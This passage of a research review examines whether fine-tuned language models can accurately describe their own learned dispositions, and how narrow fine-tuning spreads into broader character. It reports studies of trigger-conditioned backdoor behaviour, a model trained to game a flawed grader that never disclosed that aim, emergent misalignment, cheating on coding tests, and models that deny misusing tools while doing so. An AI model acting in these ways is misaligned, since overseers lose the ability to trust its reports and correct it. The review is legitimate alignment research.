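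Lindsey takes the single-vector result as a sign that these reports rely at least partly on an introspective mechanism, similar to the one that detects injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also suggests the mechanisms may be related. But the simple explanation requires no introspection, only that the choice and the report depend on the same representation.

If the explanation is right, a model that already represents distrust of thin evidence could learn from R's posts to distrust single benchmarks by strengthening that representation. The same change would affect both its verdict on the fertiliser and its answer to "Do you trust a result that rests on one benchmark?", so a correct answer would give whoever trained the model evidence that the verdict will be right too.

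A disposition that changes while the report stays the same would count against this explanation. In one of several examples, Wang and colleagues trained models to choose riskily when the prompt contained a certain trigger and safely otherwise. The models learned this almost perfectly, but they did worse than the original model at reporting whether they had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on this task. R's distrust is also conditional, since R doubts results from one benchmark and accepts well-supported ones. A model might learn when to doubt but report only that it is skeptical.

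Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to have habits such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home. They then asked open questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Fewer than 10% of the answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described the habit. These rates are far below those Bozoukov and colleagues found, possibly because many of the questions in the lottery and code tasks named the trait and offered two answers, while a model asked an open question has to work out which of its habits is relevant.

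The models still contained information about their habits. Shenoy and colleagues trained a single LoRA, which they call an introspection adapter, on many fine-tuned models at once so that each would describe its own habit. When they added it to models whose habits were not in its training, the share of correct descriptions rose to 38% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77% for the largest. Fine-tuning that gives a model a habit does not always enable the model to report it, but further training can.

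They also tried an adapter on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to show 52 behaviors that a flawed automatic grader rewards. With the adapter, the model described 16 of these behaviors, compared with 2 without it. It never reported the aim that connected them, which was to get high scores from the grader. A model trained on R's posts might similarly list doubts about particular benchmarks and surveys without stating the rule behind them.

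### Pulling the behavior and the report apart

The most direct test is to change the model's activations and see whether its choices and self-reports change together. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behavior with two psychology tasks. In one, a player turns over cards for a reward that a bad card can wipe out, and in the other, a player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-reports with a personality questionnaire and a survey about willingness to take risks.

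They built steering vectors from several sources and compared them with random vectors. Vectors made from the models' own choices in a task had a large effect on behavior in all 16 combinations tested, with a median of 42 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects. Their median effect on self-reports was only 1.8 times that standard deviation, too small to distinguish from a random vector's. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations but changed behavior in none.

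Vectors made from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" moved both, but this may not reflect the shared cause that the simple explanation needs, because the instructions also mentioned quantities, as in flipping as many cards as possible. When the researchers removed the directions associated with such surface cues, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained.

Finally, they combined a vector that changed behavior with one that changed self-reports. When the two pushed in opposite directions, the model's reports and choices diverged in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. For example, a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

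This is strong evidence that models don't start out with a single representation of risk that controls both. It is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning does, since the researchers didn't fine-tune any models. They suggest that training on risky choices, as Betley and colleagues did, may strengthen a connection that is weak in the original model.

Another of their results suggests how. The vectors made from a model's choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so a vector from the card game may have represented something closer to "turn over more cards" than to "take risks". A habit that narrow gives a model no basis for calling itself risk-loving. The fine-tuning examples in the lottery task covered varied scenarios, and a change that fits all of them is more likely to involve risk in general. If so, a model will probably describe R's distrust better after training on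 posts about many kinds of evidence than after training on a hundred posts about the same benchmark.

Whether a self-report seems accurate also depends on which behavior it is compared with. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) studied models that had not been fine-tuned to be risky or cautious in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. Among the 29 models that answered coherently enough to analyse, self-ratings on surveys did not correlate significantly with choices between lotteries, but they did predict how risky the models' advice was when people described real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. This may be partly because models often treat a lottery with small stakes as arithmetic and pick the option with the higher expected value.

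A report can therefore be informative about a model's advice but not about its gambles. Fish and colleagues' result is encouraging for R because the fertiliser question is a request for advice. It also means that fine-tuning could partly explain the close match between choices and reports in the lottery task, and that a model trained to take gambles might still give cautious advice.

A model's report could also be accurate without depending on the disposition it describes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for cases in which an intervention produces an accurate-looking report by a route that skips the relevant internal state. Injecting a concept made the small models the paper tested more inclined to answer yes, even to factual questions whose answer was no. A model with this bias would seem self-aware when asked Bozoukov and colleagues'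 question, "Is the code you write vulnerable?" The bias would not help it answer "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which is a reason to ask about a trait in several forms.

For R, one form of the question should make "yes" the wrong answer. Another should ask about AI systems in general, because *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behavior as well as its answers about itself did. The stronger test of whether the habit and the self-description share a cause would be to train R further on posts that accept single-benchmark results, to weaken its distrust. If R then accepts such results but still says it distrusts them, it learned the habit and the description separately.

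## Whether a model's report about itself is self-knowledge

A model can describe itself correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how often it gives in when a user wrongly insists that its answer is mistaken. Its training data includes many complaints that chatbots give in too easily, so it could use those to answer and often be right. Likewise, a model trained on R's posts could report that it distrusts single benchmarks by inferring this from how careful researchers usually think. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published a test that tries to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of models like it.

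### Checking a forecast against behavior

They used nine evaluations of behavior. Seven cover demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user who is wrong (sycophancy), exploiting a flawed marking scheme, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. In the other two, the model plays an airline agent whose customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid. One counts forbidden booking changes and the other counts hand-offs to a human.

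For each evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model shows the behavior in each of several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons when the user objects. The researchers tested six small or mid-sized models, and they tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, which made twelve model entries in total.

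Fifteen prediction methods then had to forecast these rates. If $y_i$ is the measured rate in condition $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the forecast, the main score is the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 means no relation. A model can therefore score well by knowing that it gives in more often on law than on chemistry, even if all its numbers are too low. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, which counts as a score of 0.

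Even a perfect forecaster would not score 1, because the measured rates are noisy. The sycophancy rates, for example, come from only 20 questions per subject. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to estimate the correlation $\rho$ between two of them. A perfect forecaster can expect a score of about $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is the *noise ceiling*. The researchers left out any combination of model and evaluation where $\rho$ was below 0.5.

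They also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, then

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

is the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model. For factual accuracy it was about 0.04, since the models found the same subjects hard. It reached about 0.97 for the airline agent's rule-breaking.

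### Taking the self out of the question

Some methods gave the model only a description of the situation, and others showed it the exact test items. For each method, the researchers also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behavior. If a model were drawing on knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than the general answers or the other models' answers do.

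| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The +0.35 needs some care, because an average of many forecasts usually beats a single one. A fairer comparison scores one model's answers at a time. Take model A's forecasts about itself, compare them with A's behavior, and then compare the same forecasts with the behavior of every other model B:

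$$\text{self-advantage} = \operatorname*{mean}_{A}\, r(\hat y^{A}, y^{A}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{A \neq B}\, r(\hat y^{A}, y^{B})$$

With the test items in view, the first term was 0.27 and the second 0.25, a self-advantage of 0.02. The other models' average measured behavior, which uses no reports, predicted a model's behavior better than any of these answers did, with a score of 0.53.

Showing a model its own measured rates in other conditions raised its score to +0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 when given the same record. When six of the models read one another's records, they predicted themselves no better than the others (0.24 and 0.25).

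These results would mean little if the models hardly differed. The bias evaluation best addresses this concern, because about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model and the test items contained all the relevant information. In that evaluation, the question about the model itself and the general question both scored +0.26. The airline results are harder to interpret, because the model saw only the start of a long conversation and may have been unable to predict the rest.

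Self-predictions made with the test items had a correlation of 0.12 with the part of a model's behavior that the other models' behavior did not predict, mostly because of the bias and sycophancy evaluations. This weak correlation could reflect self-knowledge, or a sensible reading of the items that the other models happened not to share. Self-reports from the frontier models scored only 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible.

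### What the word "you" changes

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change the level of their estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the test items. For factual accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher when they had only the description. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

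Asking a model about itself seems to prompt a statement of policy. Models tended to answer that they would never engage in the behavior, which means a rate of exactly zero, but they gave an estimate when asked about AI in general. In one comparison on identical items, models answered zero for themselves and above zero for AI in general in 27% of cases, and the reverse in 3%. Every model denied that it would ever misuse tools, although the models whose behavior varied enough to score did so about 42% of the time.

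However, the lower self-reports were sometimes more accurate. For exploiting the marking scheme, they were on average only 2 points too low, while the estimates for AI in general were 31 points too high.

### Predicting a single reply

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict a property of its own reply to a prompt, such as the reply's second character or whether it would favor the wealth-seeking option, without writing the reply first. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If only those facts mattered, both models should predict the first model's behavior equally well.

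Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the difference can't come from one model being better at the task. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies then changed its behavior, though the training data included no questions about that behavior. Where GPT-4o's replies had changed, its predictions matched the new replies 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time.

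Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing what it would write within one forward pass and then extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a single pass probably can't simulate a long reply. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, and GPT-4o predicted this for Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

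Researchers dispute whether even the narrow advantage is introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model might predict itself better than another model does because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in every model family it tested, a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behavior more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

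Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that predicting a single reply and knowing one's general tendencies are separate abilities. When they repeated Binder and colleagues' training on Llama 3.3 70B, the model's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its reports about its general tendencies only rose from +0.18 to +0.19.

### Teaching a model its own record

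The obvious remedy is to measure how a model behaves and train it to report the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They showed each model a group of similar questions, asked how many out of 100 it would answer "yes" to, and trained it to give the rate they had measured. They wanted each model to learn its own bias toward saying yes, which varies a lot between models.

The same weights produce a model's report and its behavior, so training the model to correct the report can also change what it does, which puts the measurements used for training out of date. One could measure the new behavior and train again, but the description is right only once another round no longer changes the behavior. Gemma 4 31B nearly reached that point in one round. Qwen2.5-72B did not; its new self-description correlated at 0.95 with its behavior before training and at 0.85 with its behavior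 afterwards. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most. The researchers say that it partly described its old behavior, but by their own figures its description fitted its new behavior (0.93) better than its old (0.74), so some of the self-description must have changed along with the behavior.

Training can also make a model easier for others to predict. On the bias evaluation, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22 after the training, but the average behavior of other models also predicted Llama's behavior better, by 0.13. Only 0.09 of the gain might therefore be self-knowledge. None of the training produced broad gains across evaluations. Anyone who trains a model of R to describe itself better should check its judgments again afterwards, because the training may have moved them away from R's.

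### Why trained-in traits come out better

Models could report the taste for gambles or the insecure code that fine-tuning had given them because each trait was a single, strong and recent change that set the model apart. AI systems are not known for loving risk, so a model that answered from general knowledge would get the question wrong. Ordinary tendencies, by contrast, are numerous and mostly shared. Blandfort and Pawar's test also requires a model to rank dozens of conditions by one such tendency, which is much harder than choosing between "risk" and "safety".

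"Single" is probably the least important of these features. Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o preferences made up of 500 random weights, and it still reported them far better than the original GPT-4o, which serves here as the general control. Its reports for characters it had never trained on are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because nobody checked whether another model could have given the same reports from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning may, as a side effect, have given the models a tendency to report the weights correctly.

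A model can also learn a strong preference without reporting it accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this experiment with open models and tracked their reports during training. After 1,000 steps, Qwen3-32B's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters reported well without the delay, so the delay is not general.

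The researchers found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network by the time Qwen3-32B could report them. They suspect that the mechanism that puts things into words can only use information from earlier layers. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary fine-tuning reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

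Atkinson and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to the models' choices and to their reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. This is good evidence that choices and accurate reports can share a cause. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't confirm that a particular model's report is self-knowledge.

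Shared tendencies don't fully explain this, because the models' demographic biases differed a great deal and their reports of those biases were still no more accurate than a general answer. Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that a model's next reply is represented in the forward pass that produces it, but how often the model does something across many situations may not be represented in any single pass. If that is right, a trained-in trait could be an exception when fine-tuning adds roughly the same direction to the activations whatever the input, as it did in the lottery experiments. The trait would then be present even while the model answers a question about itself.

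R's outlook lies somewhere between these cases. The fine-tuning would be recent, but the posts are varied, and R shares much of the outlook with other researchers. A model might report the few points on which R often differs sharply from colleagues, and fill in the rest from what it has learned about researchers in general.

### States a model can detect

The best evidence that models have some access of their own to their internal states comes from Lindsey, and general knowledge about AI systems can't explain it. In the experiments with injected concepts, the released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so a detection rate of 20% is hard to attribute to guessing. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. Injecting concepts also didn't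 make Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its activations to answer.

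Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might notice only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts, and couldn't tell the two apart even when given a separate option for manipulated prompts. But the researchers could not run this test on Claude, and in one of Lindsey's experiments Opus 4.1 could copy out a sentence accurately while also naming a concept injected during it. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient.

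Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and reports that it was strongest in the most capable models. Blandfort and Pawar found no such trend for general tendencies. Both findings could be right, because a model that could always detect the word "bread" in its activations might still be unable to report accurately how often it rejects a farm trial.

### Interviewing a model of R

Suppose a model trained on R's posts reports in an interview that it distrusts single benchmarks, wants to see failed replications, and worries about test questions leaking into training data. R agrees with all of it. The model may still have described a typical careful researcher, much as other models described a typical AI assistant while using the word "I".

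The matching control is to ask the same model, in the same words, what a typical researcher in R's field would say, and then compare both sets of answers with judgments that R makes separately. If the answers about the typical researcher predict R's judgments equally well, the interview has provided no information specific to R, even if its answers were accurate.

As with the standard internet skeptic, only questions on which R and the typical researcher disagree can distinguish the two. R should also answer some questions twice, a few weeks apart, because R's own consistency limits how well any model can match R's answers.

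The wording of the question could also matter. If a model speaking as R is asked how often it dismisses work from industry labs, it may reply that it judges every paper on its merits. If it is asked how often researchers like R dismiss such work, it might give a less flattering estimate, though in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments the less flattering answer was sometimes less accurate. Finding out which answer is closer would require comparing both with R's actual reviews of industry papers.

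## When training on a narrow habit changes a broad outlook

A model can describe itself accurately and still have learned the wrong thing. R's posts fit both "distrust single benchmarks" and "distrust companies", and they may also fit several broader kinds of character. This is called *underdetermination*: the evidence fits more than one conclusion equally well.

### Four readings of the same posts

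Suppose every result R has discussed was good news about a language model, rested on a single benchmark, and came with no explanation of why the model had improved. R doubted them all. R's actual rule is to doubt results that rest on a single test. But R's posts would look the same if R doubted only benchmark scores, were a pessimist who doubts all good news, or had a taste for theory and doubted anything nobody can explain. The four rules lead to different judgments only on other kinds of results.

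| Rule | New benchmark score | Fertiliser that worked on one farm | Fertiliser that worked on six farms | One farm, with a convincing chemical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt benchmark scores | Doubt | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Doubt results from a single test | Doubt | Doubt | Accept | Doubt |
| Doubt good news | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt |
| Doubt what nobody can explain | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Accept |

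Another thousand posts like these wouldn't help, because they would all fall in the first column. A post in which R accepts an unexplained result that held up on several benchmarks would be evidence against both pessimism and the taste for theory, though it wouldn't show whether R's doubts extend to farming. A post that gives R's reasons might help more.

Fine-tuning can't distinguish between the four rules either, because a model following any of them would predict R's posts equally well. The rule the model learns must therefore depend on which is easiest to reach from its existing weights.

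Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to make a model learn the narrower option. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give worse answers on other subjects. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the weights change at each step, looking for a run that learned the financial advice just as well but did less damage elsewhere. They found none with a meaningful advantage. All the runs may have reached the same solution, so a narrower one could still exist. But the researchers also cite earlier work in which models reached the general solution more easily than the narrow one. If the same is true of habits of judgment, a model may learn a general character from R's posts even though a narrower rule would fit them.

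### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a narrow habit with broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, recommended violence as a way to make quick money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only when fine-tuning increases bad behavior on prompts outside the training domain, the bad content also lies outside that domain, and the cause is not a loss of competence. A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition.

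The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If a model shows a behavior at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model shows the behavior every time. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The researchers suspect that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed because its unusual architecture let LoRA adjust the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Two people who trained different models on the same posts by R could get very different results, and they would learn little about R from the difference.

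A single overall score can also hide which behaviors have changed. Most studies ask the same eight open-ended questions and report the share of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors, most often deception. A single score for resemblance to R would have the same weakness, since a model that shares R's doubts could score the same as one that shares only R's bluntness.

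Narrow training can cause broad misalignment even when the data contains nothing malicious. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences or on harmless toilet humor. Among the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on the humor, similar to the 4.01% that another group had found after training on harmful code. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers that real people had posted on StackOverflow. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers also did, to a lesser degree. So if a model behaves differently after training on R's posts, the change may not come from anything R believes.

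An apparent change in outlook may even come from the length of the posts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

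Researchers disagree about why narrow training has broad effects. Some think it strengthens a misaligned persona that the model learned in pre-training. Others attribute the effects to the intentions implied by the training data, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of models, data and training methods, which makes it hard to test the explanations against each other.

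### A character learned in one subject

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) defend a version of the persona account in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They treat character as a hidden variable inside the model that influences its answers on every subject. Training that changes this variable through questions about health would then also change answers about cars. If an outlook works the same way, posts about benchmarks could change a model's judgment of fertiliser.

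To test the idea, they collected 6,000 user questions each on health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 answered them while playing an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or one that confidently makes things up. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on one character's answers in one subject and tested them on other subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models on incorrect advice that had no particular character.

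Both models showed the characters in the new subjects, with sycophancy and fabrication appearing strongly and evil more weakly. The models trained on evil answers scored much higher for harmful intent than those trained on incorrect advice, which scored close to zero. They also kept nearly all of their accuracy on a general knowledge test, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered it. A model can apparently take on a new character without losing the knowledge it needs for new subjects.

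The comparison with incorrect advice is weaker than it looks because the judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Answers that were merely wrong didn't count, so the scoring favored openly malicious training data. Vaugrante and colleagues had found a large rise in harmfulness after training on wrong trivia answers.

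The spread across subjects is the more useful result for R. Like these datasets, R's posts all come from a single character. But GPT-5 had instructions to make the character obvious in every answer, while R's distrust shows only occasionally.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the idea of a general evil persona. They collected 822 prompts and measured how far each one lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so single prompts are probably harder to predict.

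They then prompted the original models to be evil. These models also gave harmful answers, but on average their harmfulness was almost unrelated to distance. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models generalize from their particular training data rather than switch to an evil persona.

This is good evidence against a character that shows equally strongly everywhere, but it doesn't rule out one that shows more in familiar situations, as people's characters often do. Either way, someone who tests a model of R only on software questions will overestimate how well it would handle a farm trial.

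### Sports teams and politics

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, incorrectly predicted which broad character a narrow preference would bring out in a model. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from coastal US states when asked for its favorite, and another to name teams from the American South. Terry used fewer than 100 examples for each copy, all with the same question. Because Americans associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics, Terry expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative.

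Both copies then rated their support for nine causes and parties from 0 to 9. The original model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the two copies spread theirs more widely. But the copies mostly resembled each other, and neither moved clearly to the left or the right. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain that 1, it sometimes defended the score and sometimes said it had meant 9.

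Terry suggests that the copies may just have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denies having any. They may also have become less coherent, which would make their answers more varied without giving them new beliefs. Either explanation fits both datasets, because both consist of blunt answers to a question about personal taste. The regional difference that interested Terry was small compared with what the examples had in common.

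If Terry had trained only the coastal copy, its greater support for abortion might have looked like the predicted shift to the left. A test of R's outlook therefore needs a second model, trained on another researcher's posts that are similar to R's in subject, length and format. If both models become more doubtful about fertiliser, the change may come from training on blog posts about research, whoever wrote them.

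### Predicting the spread from one subject to another

The direction of a change can be hard to predict, but its spread across domains may be more regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to have one of two personas. The unsafe persona, learned from questions about medicine or extreme sports, gives dangerous advice. The sycophantic persona, learned from questions about law or medicine, agrees with whatever the user believes. The researchers then measured how often each persona appeared in the training domain and in others, such as home repairs or finance.

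They converted each rate $p$ with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which turns 16% into about −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. After this conversion, the two rates fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}})$$

The slope $\beta$ measures how much of an increase inside the training domain carries over to the other domain. Suppose the slope is 0.5, and a model shows a persona 50% of the time inside the domain and 16% of the time outside it. If more training raises the first rate to 84%, the line predicts that the second will rise to about 31%.

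For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted models of different families and sizes. A line fitted to four models typically explained 67% of the variation in the fifth for the unsafe persona and 94% for the sycophantic one. Some models were exceptions. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

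Sycophancy was about as common outside the training domain as inside it, so a model that learned to agree with users about law agreed with them about as often on money. Unsafe advice spread much less, possibly because agreeing takes no knowledge of the subject, whereas giving dangerous advice about wiring requires some knowledge of its dangers. R's distrust probably falls between the two, because a model can learn a doubtful tone as easily as agreement, but to doubt the right results it has to notice what each one is based on.

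Common ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slope. A lower LoRA rank or a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. The choice of layers mattered more. With medical training and home-repair tests, the unsafe persona's slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. In one case, training the first three layers gave a steeper slope than training the whole model (1.15 versus 0.82). Sycophancy spread equally well either way.

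Someone who wants R's doubts to carry over to new subjects might therefore try training the early layers, which also helped one of Atkinson and colleagues' models to report its preferences. But the regularity may be less remarkable than the close fit suggests, because some training runs taught the model almost nothing and others taught it the persona thoroughly, and both rates would tend to rise as the model learned more. The line would also predict only how far distrust or pessimism spreads, not which of the two a model has learned.

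### Which character takes on the habit

A habit can spread to every subject and still appear only under certain instructions. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 answers that showed a bad character, each to a question preceded by a trigger phrase, and 500 ordinary answers to questions without the phrase. The models showed the bad character strongly when the phrase was present, but only about as much as before training when the phrase was absent.

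In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for how closely a habit stays tied to such a context. They think a model's default persona, the Assistant, influences all the others it can play. Training in a context close to the default would change what the personas share, so the habit would spread, while training in a context far from it would mostly change the persona specific to that context.

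They tested this with system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four habits, such as mentioning goblins, flattering users or cheating on coding tests. They used 15 system prompts for each habit and trained a separate copy of each model with each prompt, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. They scored each one by subtracting the habit's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt, so a high score means that the habit appeared mainly under the training prompt. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far the activations under the training prompt were from those under the default one.

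Habits stayed more local when the training prompt was farther from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. A model that had learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them in many other contexts.

The researchers then reduced the distance from the default by training a model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would without the prompt. They then taught it to cheat under that prompt. Cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the mentor prompt than under the others without the first step, which eliminated the difference. For goblins, the same step only reduced the difference from 61.9 points to 51.3, so distance from the default can't be the whole explanation.

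Zhao and colleagues also confined a habit by penalising changes to the model's responses under the default prompt. In Qwen, this cut mentions of goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

If the rule holds for R, putting "You are R" before every post would probably make the model's use of R's judgments depend on that instruction. This would suit forecasts of R's opinions, but not an assistant that should always weigh evidence as R does. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts, however, and they don't know whether the rule applies when a document supplies the context. A blog post with R's name at the top may supply such a context, and the model might then show R's habits only when writing blog posts.

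### Opinions and values that change together

R's outlook includes more than one habit, so changing one may change others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, studied this using US public opinion. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, to match the shares of Americans who chose each answer in Pew Research Center surveys. The training questions came from one of eight topics, such as religion, gender or COVID, and the test questions came from the other seven.

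In all but one combination of topics, training on one topic brought the model's opinions on another closer to the public's. The gains were largest when the model was trained on COVID or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and when it was trained on technology and tested on the culture around it. Jo concludes that opinions carry over best between related topics.

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with opinions. In another experiment with the same model, Jo adjusted a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The setting contains no information about what anyone believes, but adjusting it reduced the average distance to the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.17. That is more than half the reduction from fine-tuning, which brought the distance to 0.13 on new questions. Training on religion could therefore help with questions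 about technology just by teaching the model that people disagree. The stronger gains between related topics are better evidence that opinions carried over, but they concern the average of a whole population, and R's combination of views may be unusual.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether anyone can predict, before training, which values will change together. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

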